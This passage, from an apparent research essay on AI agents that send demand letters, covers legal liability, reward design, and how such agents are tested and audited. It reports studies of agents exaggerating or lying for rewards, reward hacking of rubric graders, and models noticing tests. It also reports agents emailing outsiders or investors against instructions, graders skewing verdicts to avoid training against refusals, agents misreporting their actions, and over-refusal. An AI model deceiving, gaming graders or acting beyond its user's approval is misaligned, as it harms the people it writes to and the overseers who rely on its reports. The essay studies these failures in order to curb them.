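| Consumer protection | The deployer or developer | The company used deceptive or unfair practices | The café bought nothing, and often only a regulator can bring the case |

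Defamation is the legal claim that best fits the café's loss. In Britain, the charity CPAG notes that an energy supplier can owe damages for libel or slander if it makes untrue, damaging statements while wrongly chasing a debt. Holding the developer liable is harder. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host faced embezzlement allegations, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim. That reason may not apply to the café, because a food hall that receives a formal complaint may well believe it.

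From December 9, 2026, a new EU product liability directive treats software as a product. It wouldn't help the café, because it compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for a cancelled lease.

Whether a law depends on the sender's state of mind also matters. A court can apply the "ought to know" standard of England's harassment law to a company's automated system. Section 512(f) requires a knowing misrepresentation, which is harder to prove if no person read the copyright notice. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, described a similar gap in US hacking law to a Senate subcommittee in 2026. That law requires a person to access a computer intentionally, which Ohm said fits poorly when an agent does it unprompted.

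Under fairly well settled law, a company cannot escape liability by blaming its software, and a deployer's terms of service do not take away the rights of a stranger who never agreed to them. Courts have not settled how to divide a loss between the user, the deployer and the developer, or whether a developer owes recipients a duty of care. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

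The most common harm probably has no legal remedy. A shop that loses an hour to a polite but mistaken complaint is unlikely to win under any of these laws, and few shops would sue over so small a loss.

### DoNotPay and Garfield AI

DoNotPay is an American subscription service that advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.*, a subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault only had to give its chatbot a short phrase describing the assault. The service then wrote a half-page letter containing that phrase, a sum of money and a warning that failure to settle could lead to a costly judgment. It also offered to mail the letter to the other side.

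The DoNotPay subscriber chose to send the demand, and no lawyer had to approve it. The FTC alleged that the company had not hired lawyers to test the quality of its letters. Subscribers complained that it failed to ask for relevant facts and produced documents unfit for use.

In January 2025 the FTC ordered DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service performs like a human lawyer unless it has proper evidence. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and the FTC may use the money to compensate customers. The order provides nothing for people who received demand letters from those customers, so anyone who got a baseless demand would have to bring their own case against the subscriber or the company.

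DoNotPay kept operating after the order. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) still listed letters and small claims filings among DoNotPay's services in May. On a podcast by Info-Tech Research Group, founder Joshua Browder described a shift from simple templates to AI agents that negotiate directly with companies, sometimes with the companies' chatbots.

Garfield AI is an English law firm that uses AI to help businesses collect unpaid debts. The solicitors' regulator, the SRA, authorised it in spring 2025 after checking how it would control quality and avoid conflicts of interest. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access To Justice* (2025) reports that its services start at £2 and cover debts of up to £10,000. The client must approve every step, and the system cannot propose case law, which reduces the risk of invented cases. Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces,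 and the firm must carry insurance to protect its clients.

As of April 2026, a lawyer also reviewed every document written with a language model before it went out, according to co-founder Philip Young (Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*). Young added that the lawyers rarely changed anything, and that the human check might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

In June, a freelance HR consultant won £7,000 in unpaid fees at a trial Garfield had prepared, according to Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial in England court*. *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reports that no lawyer oversaw the work before the trial. That conflicts with what Young said in April, unless the firm worked differently on this case. Either way, the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* names Young as the firm's head of legal practice, so the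 regulator knows whom to question.

The strength of Young's argument for dropping the check depends on how much a mistake in the letter could cost the recipient. Suppose a lawyer finds a serious mistake in one letter out of 200. If such a mistake costs the recipient £1,000, each check prevents £5 of harm on average, enough to justify two minutes of a lawyer's time at £150 an hour. If the letter accuses someone of fraud and a mistake could cost them £50,000, each check prevents up to £250 of harm on average, enough to justify 100 minutes.

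Garfield's insurance mainly protects its clients. Someone Garfield wrongly pursues for a debt can report the solicitors to the SRA, which people contacted through DoNotPay cannot do, but making a report is not the same as claiming compensation.

### Who should bear the cost

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When an AI agent makes a false claim, who that is depends on the kind of mistake.

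A user who invents a grievance should pay for the harm it causes, because she can prevent the lie more easily than anyone else. She also knows what happened and keeps the refund if the complaint succeeds. But she can't inspect the model or redesign the mail tool, and the risk of a large bill could deter the people who most need help with a valid complaint.

Most honest mistakes are different. Suppose a deployer's agents send 10,000 letters a year, and 300 of them are wrong because the agent misread a delivery record. If each wrong letter costs its recipient $50, the total harm is $15,000. Users could spend five minutes checking the record for each letter, but at $30 an hour that would take $25,000 of their time. The deployer could build an automatic check for $2,000 that catches 80% of the errors and prevents $12,000 of the harm.

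If the same model misreads records for fifty deployers, the developer may be able to fix the fault for all of them at once, and should bear more of the cost. But the developer does not control a deployer's approval screen or its cap on reminders, and may never see the letters. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who the deployers are. If developers had to pay for every false claim, they might train their models to refuse to write legal letters altogether.

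By default, the deployer should compensate the recipient first, then recover the money from a user who lied or a developer whose model was defective. The recipient doesn't know what the user typed or how the model works, and shouldn't have to find out before anyone pays. Deployers can spread the cost through their prices. In the delivery example, paying for all the harm would add $1.50 to the price of each letter, or about 50 cents if the deployer also builds the check. Compulsory insurance, which English solicitors have, would help if a small deployer went bankrupt. Somebody who runs an open-source agent on their own computer is both user and deployer, so they would have to compensate the recipient first.

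Deployers would reasonably object that a person who writes a mistaken complaint by hand usually pays nothing. Charging for every unsuccessful complaint would also give firms a reason to contest sound ones. Compensation should therefore cover only documented costs from errors that a reasonable check would have caught. The dishwasher seller would then get a prompt withdrawal but no money, because the agent had checked the evidence it could reach and the neighbour was abroad.

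## Training models to make demands properly

A deployer that has to pay for its agents' wrong claims will want a model that makes fewer of them. The mail tool can hold a letter or count reminders, but it cannot check whether "your driver stole it" is a fair reading of the evidence, so the model has to learn to judge that in training.

Developers train agents largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

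### Why rewarding refunds teaches exaggeration

The obvious reward for an agent that seeks refunds is the money it recovers. Suppose an honest letter has a 50% chance of recovering the $640 for the dishwasher, and a letter that overstates the evidence has a 60% chance. The honest letter recovers $320 on average and the overstated one $384. Training on that reward therefore favours overstatement, even if nobody at the developer wants the model to lie.

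Rewarding user satisfaction has much the same effect, because the seller, who knows which claims were false, does not rate the agent. The user does, and sees only a forceful letter and, more often, a refund.

The developer can penalize the model whenever a grader catches an overstatement. If the grader catches one in four, the penalty must exceed $256 to outweigh the $64 gain from overstating ($64 ÷ 0.25). But graders also wrongly flag some honest letters. If the grader flags 5% of them, overstating raises the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed $320 ($64 ÷ 0.20). An honest letter then loses more than $16 on average. That hardly matters for a $640 claim, but a $30 claim with a 50% chance of success is worth only $15, so the model would learn to drop such claims.

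Giving no reward for a flagged letter would be better. With the same error rates, the honest letter is worth $304 on average (95% of $320) and the overstated one $288 (75% of $384). The penalty is smaller for smaller claims, so small honest claims are still worth making. But the margin is thin. If the grader caught only one overstatement in five instead of one in four, the overstated letter would again be worth more.

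*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) studied a similar problem in a simulated marketplace. Under competitive pressure, sellers' agents invented product features in 63–80% of listings, despite an instruction to be honest. The platform could not check the products and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. The researchers therefore penalised a seller only for complaints above the rate an honest seller would get by mistake. The agents invented much less when they lost sales by lying and a note prompted them to reconsider after their rating fell. The researchers changed the agents' incentives and prompts without retraining them, but a developer could build the same tolerance for mistaken complaints into a training reward.

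### Models trained to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model learns only from success. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts, each based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. Twenty simulated readers commented on two drafts and chose one. The model then trained on the draft that most readers chose. In the version shown below, it also learned to predict the readers' comments.

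| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misstatements before training | Misstatements after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

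Misstatements rose in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Training Llama on sales added about three misleading pitches per thousand. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar traits, misleading sales pitches increased again, but the rate of false election claims did not change on average.

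Bargaining is closer to a dispute over a refund. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to haggle, rewarding it only for its share of the gain from a deal. The model got better prices but became less honest, although nothing in the reward favoured deception. On a scale from 0 to 4, its honesty score fell by 0.35 points as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. When the trained buyer could exchange only offers, without written messages, its price advantage almost disappeared. This matters for formal demands because they consist almost entirely of writing.

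*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Its test, KnownLieBench, gives customer service agents a business reason to deny customers what they are owed. Training models to favour the company did not clearly make them lie more often, and training them to be honest significantly reduced lying. These were small training runs on a few open-weight models, so they do not rule out the effect that Miceli-Barone and colleagues found.

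*DecepEval* (2026) tested agents under incentives to deceive and found that they invented facts less often than they withheld inconvenient ones, overstated what they had finished or relied on conclusions already proved wrong. A grader that checks only for false statements would miss a letter that leaves out the delivery record.

### Training on principles and reasons

Developers can train a model on a written set of principles, as Anthropic does with its constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made one set of training examples. A model used a section of the constitution to write a question from an invented user facing a difficult choice, such as how to settle a copyright dispute. It improved the question, drafted advice, and then rewrote the advice to match the constitution more closely. Anthropic trained a model on the results.

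Training examples worked better when they included reasons as well as the right answers. In tests that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%. The advice examples did at least as well with a small fraction of the data, but the rate was 19% without the final rewrite.

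This method suits formal demands, because "Should I tell my landlord I'll report him to the tax office?" is this kind of question. Training on such questions is still a proposal, as is applying *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) to formal demands. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* trains a model to check its draft against each principle it is given, then revise the draft. Each training example comes with a random selection of principles, so the model learns the procedure rather than a fixed list. A deployer could then supply the rules of the country where the user lives.

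However, a model may stop following its principles if training rewards it for breaking them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught an open-weight OpenAI model a short constitution and then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The constitution slowed the rise in harmful answers, but by the end the model answered such requests nearly as often as one that had never learned it. The model reasoned that its rules did not apply before 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the other model.

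Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their training lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, that later training was not designed to reward breaking the principles. A model that learns honesty and is then rewarded for getting refunds could come to treat a false claim like "our lawyers have prepared a lawsuit" as merely firm wording. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also found that the effects of a related method varied widely across six models.

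### Graders with a checklist

A grader can check a demand more reliably if it has the full case file, including facts that the agent has not seen, and works through a list:

1. Split the letter into assertions and find the evidence for each one.
2. Check that the wording is no stronger than the evidence.
3. Check that each threatened step is lawful, open to the user, intended by her and approved by her.
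4. Look for evidence against the claim that the letter leaves out.
5. Check that the letter asks clearly for everything the evidence supports.

*MetaRubric* (2026) includes a grader of this type. It gives separate scores for whether a response meets a requirement, includes the necessary content and has evidence for it. It also scores the evidence for the response as a whole, so an unsupported claim counts against the model even if no item on the list mentions it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) adds tools for the grader. One such tool could look up a statute cited in a demand letter.

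Models can learn to exploit checklists too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found graders that gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, or for a claim the response never made. After training, the model won comparisons only on completeness and lost on overall quality. An item such as "states a legal basis" would reward an invented statute and a longer letter, so the checklist also needs items that subtract points for errors. Checklist graders for assertions and threats in formal demands are still only a proposal.

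### Simulated recipients

Training a model only to write single demand letters doesn't teach it how to handle what happens after it sends one. A developer can have another model play the recipient, and should include recipients who answer fairly, don't reply, or prove the claim false. Recipients should stay silent about as often when the claim is wrong as when it is right. Otherwise the model will learn to treat silence as a sign of guilt, which is how Claude 3.5 Haiku treated it in Vending-Bench.

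The simulated recipient must also check the agent's claims. In KnownLieBench, customers with little trust in the agent caught about 72% of lies from the 11 models that lied most, while very trusting customers caught about 32%. Training a model only against trusting recipients would teach it that lying usually works.

Researchers have tried related training for debt collection, where creditors make formal demands. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) used simulated debtors and trained a small model to recover more debt more efficiently. This objective is close to the reward that encourages exaggeration.

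*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) trained a Thai debt-collection agent to follow legal procedure. On a call, the agent must confirm that it has reached the debtor before it mentions the debt, then identify itself and the creditor and state the amount. The training used 2,506 conversations based on 297 versions of such procedures. On procedures it had not seen, the agent passed 40 of 43 test scenarios, up from 15 before training. A model three times its size without this training passed 37.

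The agent speaks only sentences that the creditor has approved, so it cannot invent a threat. It could still demand money from someone who has already paid if the creditor's records are wrong. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues also used one document to create both the training examples and the tests. The document contained 11 defects, and the tests could not detect three of them. A developer should therefore write the grader's checklist separately from the training examples.

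### Learning to withdraw a claim

Models do not reliably take back their own errors. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) gave three small models wrong answers they had produced earlier and let them continue writing. The models could recognise these errors when asked separately, but retracted at most about a quarter of them. Training on examples that retracted wrong answers and stood by correct ones improved retraction. The study left out reasoning models, which retract more often.

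A training example for a formal demand would begin after the agent has sent the letter. The seller supplies a photograph of the dishwasher, the agent checks it with the user, and the agent then withdraws the claim from everyone who received it. Training on such cases is also only a proposal. It would fail if the reward still counted the $640 refund after the evidence had disproved the claim, because the agent would then score higher by keeping quiet than by withdrawing.

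### Refusals and timid letters

A grader that only subtracts points for errors would give a perfect score to a model that refuses to write any letters, because that model never makes a false accusation. Suppose 100 users ask for help and 80 have good claims worth an average of $320 each. If the model refuses them all, those 80 users lose $25,600 in total. Needless hedging also costs users money. If it lowers the chance of a $640 refund from 50% to 40%, the user loses $64 on average, the same amount she would have gained from exaggeration.

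The reward should therefore still count money recovered, but only money the user is owed. In a simulation, the developer knows that amount. An agent that recovers $640 for a user with a good claim should score well, and one that gives up after the first refusal should not.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) illustrates excessive caution with a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good response writes the plan, and the bad one first asks the user to justify the company ethically. A user with a broken dishwasher should not have to justify her complaint ethically either.

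### Paired scenarios

To teach a model to tell a good claim from a bad one, the developer can write two versions of a case that differ only in the fact that decides whether the claim is good. The developer then rewards the model only when it gets both versions right. A model that always makes the demand, or always holds back, gets only one version right and scores zero. Guessing scores 25% on average, and a model has to find the deciding fact to do better than that.

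The dishwasher case could provide these pairs:

| Same in both versions | The agent should go ahead | The agent should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The record says a neighbour has the dishwasher | The neighbour writes that she never received it | The neighbour writes that it is in her garage |
| The user wants the letter to mention court | She intends to file if the seller refuses | She says that she would never file |
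| The seller has not answered | The 14 days have passed | Four days have passed |
| The seller sends a signed receipt | The receipt is for another order | The user confirms that she signed it |

KnownLieBench shows that researchers can build cases this way. It starts from written rules, such as a refund policy, and varies the facts that decide whether the customer qualifies. This produced 64 cases in which the company owes the customer something and 48 in which it is right to refuse. Before each conversation, the benchmark also checks that the model can work out the correct answer, to separate lies from ignorance. It includes debt collection, but it trains and tests the company's agent, and pairs for a consumer's agent are still a proposal.

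The two versions in each training pair must differ only in the fact that matters. Khursheed and colleagues also used pairs, in which the same request appeared once in plain words and once as a maths problem. They rewarded harmful answers only to the maths version, and the model learned to respond to the maths wording. If every good claim in a training set is neatly written and every bad one is full of spelling mistakes, a model may likewise learn to count bad spelling against a user's claim.

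### Firm rules, judgement and the law

A developer has to decide which of these norms the model should follow without exception. OpenAI argues that explicit rules make behaviour more predictable and help a model that cannot see the user's whole situation, and that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make. But rules cannot anticipate every case, and software cannot always check whether an agent has followed them. In one typical procedure that Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues used, software could check only eight of the 35 rules, even though the agent spoke only approved sentences.

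Firm rules suit steps in a formal demand that are easy to recognise and hard to undo. For example, an agent should never offer to hide a crime for money, or report someone to the police without the user's fresh approval. Word choice needs judgement, because "ignored" is a fair word for two unanswered emails in some cases but not others, and a rule banning it would weaken many good complaints.

The law is one source of firm rules. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws, because agents can increasingly do things that would be illegal if a person did them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before giving agents official power, governments should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed otherwise. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), which critically evaluates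 this approach, explains that agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

Under this approach, an agent would refuse to send a letter like Mauro's to Flatley, however firmly the user insisted. Legal duties for agents might also help where liability depends on what the sender knew. If nobody had read a false copyright notice before the agent sent it, a court could ask what evidence the agent had.

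Obeying the law is harder when courts disagree, as California's have over which threats amount to extortion. A developer can train the agent to avoid threats that might be illegal. An agent should also avoid many things that the law permits. For example, a shopper who bluffs about suing a shop often breaks no law, so a model trained only to obey the law might still write the bluff for her.

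## Testing and auditing agents that make demands

An agent trained on cases like the dishwasher dispute may still handle a real one badly. The developer or deployer can test the agent on simulated disputes before release. After release, somebody has to check the letters it sends.

### Turning the dishwasher case into a test

The tester gives the agent a simulated mailbox with the receipt, the terms of sale and a record that the dishwasher went to a neighbour. Other models play the user and the seller. The agent can use email, web forms and a phone line, but nothing it sends leaves the simulation. A simulated clock jumps from one deadline to the next, so a dispute that would last a month takes minutes.

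The tester then varies three parts of the case. Either the neighbour has the machine or the driver left it at the wrong house. The user is calm, insists that the letter call the driver a thief, or stops answering. The seller pays, refuses, asks for another week, sends a photograph of the box in a hallway, or doesn't reply. That makes 30 versions (2 × 3 × 5), or 300 runs if each is run ten times. The photograph shows the neighbour's hallway in half of the versions that include it and a stranger's in the rest, so an agent can't pass by always giving in when the seller sends one.

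The agent has to act in the test, because its answers about what it should do can mislead. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked ten models whether they would take a proposed action, such as deleting a file, or check with the user, then gave them the same 48 scenarios as tasks with simulated tools. All ten checked less often when they had to act. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but a quiz about when to send a complaint would probably make an agent look more careful than it is.

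The user's presence and behaviour can also affect how an agent acts. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations, some with a user the agent could consult and some with only written instructions. With a user present, the share of agents that misinformed the other side, invented urgency or went outside the agreed terms rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Part of the increase remained even when the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

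Agents with a user also presented flexible preferences as fixed conditions in 17% of runs, up from 3%. In one run, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". The misconduct did not get users better deals, so a test that measured only the money would have missed it.

### What to score

| Measure | What to count |
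|---|---|
| False assertions | Statements in each letter that the case file contradicts and, separately, misleading omissions |
| Improper threats | Threats that fail any part of the four-part test |
| Contacts per week | The most emails, forms and calls that one recipient gets in any seven days |
| Disclosure | Messages that correctly state that an AI sent them and whether the user approved them |
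| Unapproved recipients | People and organisations that the agent contacts without permission |
| Withdrawal | Recipients of a disproved claim who get a withdrawal, and how long it takes |
| Abandoned claims | Sound claims that the agent refuses, weakens or drops too early |

Software can count contacts and compare addresses with the user's plan. A grader needs the whole case file to judge assertions and threats, including the user's real intentions, which the tester writes down before the run. The last measure detects refusals and timid letters.

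The tester should report an agent's overall accuracy separately from how often it changes its decision when an important detail changes. Pochampally's crude keyword rule agreed with human annotators in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule changed its decision in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important detail. An agent that threatens court whenever the word "refund" appears could likewise get a respectable overall score.

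The tester should also record what the agent tried to send. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested Fo, a personal assistant made by their company, Wajo AI. Fo tried to send much the same unrequested emails with its guardrails on as with them off, including one to a landlord the user was only complaining about. A guardrail held these emails until the user answered. That protects the landlord, but if the guardrail fails, the model will send the email.

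### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent accuses nobody falsely in 300 runs. If its true rate of false accusations were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If an agent makes no false accusations in 300 test runs, the tester can be about 95% confident that its true rate of false accusations is below 1%. One false accusation in those 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. Even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false accusations in 100,000 letters. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without a false accusation.

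The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Ten runs of the same version may all succeed or fail together, and in the worst case the 300 runs give only 30 independent results, which raises the limit to almost 10%. It would be better to write 300 disputes that differ in goods, sellers and kinds of evidence than to repeat one dispute 300 times.

Olieslagers and colleagues set traps for Fo in 172 runs and found no clear harm in any of them. By the same calculation, the true rate of clear harm on such traps could be as high as 1.7%. It could be higher if runs of the same task tend to turn out the same way, because the 172 runs came from only 60 tasks.

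Traps are also more common in tests than in real disputes. If one real dispute in 20 has a misleading delivery record, an agent that fails on 1% of those would send about 50 bad letters per 100,000 disputes.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs. A developer needs roughly 2,300 runs of each version to have a good chance of noticing that an update cut failures from 2% to 1%.

### What existing tests have found

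No public test appears to score formal demands directly. Several cover parts of the job, and the earliest of them involved real customers.

Andon Labs described in August 2025 how it monitored the agents that ran its seven office vending machines. Staff could read almost every customer conversation, but not all the reasoning, tool use and messages between agents, so other models checked short, overlapping stretches of this material for obvious misconduct. A reasoning model occasionally reviewed much longer stretches. The short stretches often lacked the history needed to check whether an agent's statement was true. Similarly, a monitor given a demand letter without the delivery record could not check the letter's claims about delivery.

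In the clearest incident with an outsider, a customer pretending to have $1 million to spend asked an agent for new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email to MIT proposing a licensing deal, but a human reviewer stopped it. In nearly all the deception Andon Labs found, an agent invented something to please the person asking. One agent made up a safety inspection report because somebody kept requesting it. An agent with this tendency could also make up evidence for an insistent user.

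Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of the testing. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the users and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls, and a judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Some models tried to report wrongdoing by their fictional employers without being asked, even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. They did this more often when their instructions gave them more independence. The results don't show how a model handles a report that a user has requested, but a researcher could write that scenario in an afternoon.

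In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to search for serious failures. In one simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a payment from investors. In some runs it helped the founder. In another, it sent the investors a misleading notice. After finding stronger evidence, it warned them not to rely on the notice, although the founder had told it to stop. The warning was well founded, but it would count as a failure in the dishwasher test because it went to recipients the user had not approved.

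The test by Olieslagers and colleagues comes closest to measuring how a consumer's agent treats outsiders. Its simulated businesses and people have their own inboxes, and its traps check for violations such as emailing somebody without permission or stating something without a source. Each trap has a matching case in which the agent should go ahead. Wajo AI's agent, Fo, avoided violations in 94% of its trap runs, compared with 59% to 75% for three models with only basic instructions. Fo went ahead when it should have slightly less often than those models did, at 91% compared with 94% to 95%. Wajo AI was testing its own product, so somebody else needs to repeat the comparison.

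*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on disputes over refunds, bills and similar matters, mainly to see whether they served the user faithfully. When a company stonewalled, the models escalated in only 56% of cases, although they always had the option, so agents evidently abandon claims as well as overstate them.

In one of these disputes, an agent wrote that unless the company agreed to at least $145, the customer "will be forced to file a formal complaint". Liu counted this as a failure because it revealed the lowest sum the customer would accept. The scoring did not cover whether the customer intended to complain. Liu has written a procedure for grading false claims to the other side but has not yet used it in the published results.

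Other tests are less directly relevant. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) measures an agent's loyalty to the user, and mentions that the company Pine AI already handles phone disputes for customers. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tests the company's agent instead of the customer's. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how far assistants trust their users, includes a refund claim that the assistant cannot check and a complaint to a landlord about a neighbour.

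### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in Vending-Bench, may behave better than it would with a real seller. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) counters this with a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and with scenarios that researchers rewrote to remove obvious clues. Together, these measures led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. A model can also notice a test without mentioning it, which is much harder to measure.

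In the more realistic scenarios, some models never noticed the opportunities for misconduct, because the researchers had placed them later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material. A tester might plant a document about the seller's unpaid taxes to see whether the agent uses it as a threat. If the agent never opens the document, the run doesn't test its restraint, so the tester should check what the agent read before counting the run as a pass.

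Using real materials also makes tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave instructions, tool definitions and code from real use to Petri's auditor. A model asked which of two conversations was real then wrongly picked the test 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. Random guessing would give 50%. For demands, the equivalent would be real correspondence between shops and customers, used with their permission and without their names.

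### Graders that make mistakes

AI graders can give a wrong score even when they can identify the right one. Lynch and colleagues gave AI graders conversations in which a model had refused an instruction, and asked whether the model had complied. The right answer was always "no", but they also told the graders that developers would use a "no" to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the stated consequence was reversed.

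The refusals concerned mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI models, which Claude models often treat as moral issues. Judges from other companies made far fewer of these errors. A grader might still excuse a false accusation against a landlord who seems to deserve it. When compliance was defined precisely, Mythos Preview's wrong answers fell to 6.7%, but the model gave no usable answer in 75.6% of cases. A tester should therefore define each measure exactly, avoid telling the grader how the scores will be used, and let it answer "cannot tell".

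Ordinary mistakes are common too. In the test by Olieslagers and colleagues, graders flagged violations in 163 runs of the three models with basic instructions. The researchers read those runs and found clear harm in only 76. The rest were debatable cases, grading errors or faults in the test.

The grader in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* checks every factual claim in a conversation but does not count omissions as false claims. A test of demand letters that used the same grading instructions would have to score omissions separately.

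False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 letters contain a false accusation, and the grader catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the sound letters. It flags 288 letters, and only 90 of them are bad. A person should read all 288, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many bad letters the grader missed.

### Checking letters after release

So that real letters can be audited, the deployer should log which source supports each assertion, who approved the text and when, and where the letter went. The log for the first dishwasher letter would link "she has not received it" to the user's message, and "it went to a neighbour" to the delivery record as it stood on March 3. The mail tool should write the log, because Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes misreport their own actions.

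A log like this contains parts of the user's mailbox. The deployer can limit the privacy risk by storing only the passages that a letter relies on, restricting who may open them, and deleting them once nobody can bring a claim about the letter.

Auditors can then draw a random sample. Reading 300 letters at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, which is feasible for a deployer that sends 100,000 letters a year. But if only 200 of those 100,000 are police reports, a sample of 300 will probably contain one or none. Auditors should therefore read every police report and sample the complaints and reminders. They should also sample disputes in which the agent decided not to write, which a sample of letters would miss.

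Recipients know things that are missing from the log, such as whether a driver was on holiday on the day of the supposed theft, but they currently have few ways to report this information. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found 30 documents about AI agents in which the effects on outsiders were clearly visible, but those outsiders rarely got notice, a reference number or a way to challenge what the agent had done. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a company that cannot tell whose account is behind the millions of automated queries slowing down its service.

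The web page linked from the code in the dishwasher letter could include a form for objections, which should go to a person. After an objection, the agent should recheck its evidence before it writes again. The objection should not cancel the claim, because firms would then have a reason to object to every letter. Since firms may object even to valid claims, the number of objections is a poor measure of how often an agent is wrong, though a sudden rise after an update is a good reason to investigate.

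Some errors deserve an incident report, for example a false accusation against a named person, a report sent to an authority without the user's approval, or the same mistake in many letters. The incident report should go to the developer, which may need to fix the model for other deployers. It should state what happened, how many recipients were affected and whether each has received a withdrawal. Most public reports about agents are news stories or summaries of them. An incident report with the log attached would settle questions they leave open, such as whether ChatGPT emailed the FBI.

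### A public record of demands

Lumen, a research project at Harvard University, has collected takedown notices since 2002. Google and some other companies voluntarily send it copies of the requests they receive, and Lumen makes them searchable. Urban and colleagues could publish an error rate for automated copyright notices because they could sample the notices from this database. In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, used it to identify more than 30,000 notices that appeared to rely on backdated copies of news articles to get the originals removed, a pattern that a publisher could not have seen from a single notice.

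A similar database of demands by AI agents would expose a deployer whose agents send the same invented claim to hundreds of shops. It would also reveal more private information than Lumen does. Takedown notices mostly concern material that is already online, whereas a complaint to a hospital may describe an illness. A false accusation against a driver would do more damage if anyone could search for it. Removing names is not always enough, because a complaint about the only dentist in a small town identifies the dentist.

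The CFPB publishes consumers' own accounts of their complaints only if they agree, and removes personal details first. Publishing agents' letters would mean protecting the recipient and anyone named, as well as the user. A safer approach would be to publish only figures for each deployer, such as the number of demands of each type, objections and withdrawals, and let approved researchers read the letters under a duty of confidentiality. The public could compare deployers, and researchers could still look for patterns like Tewari's.

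### Who can audit

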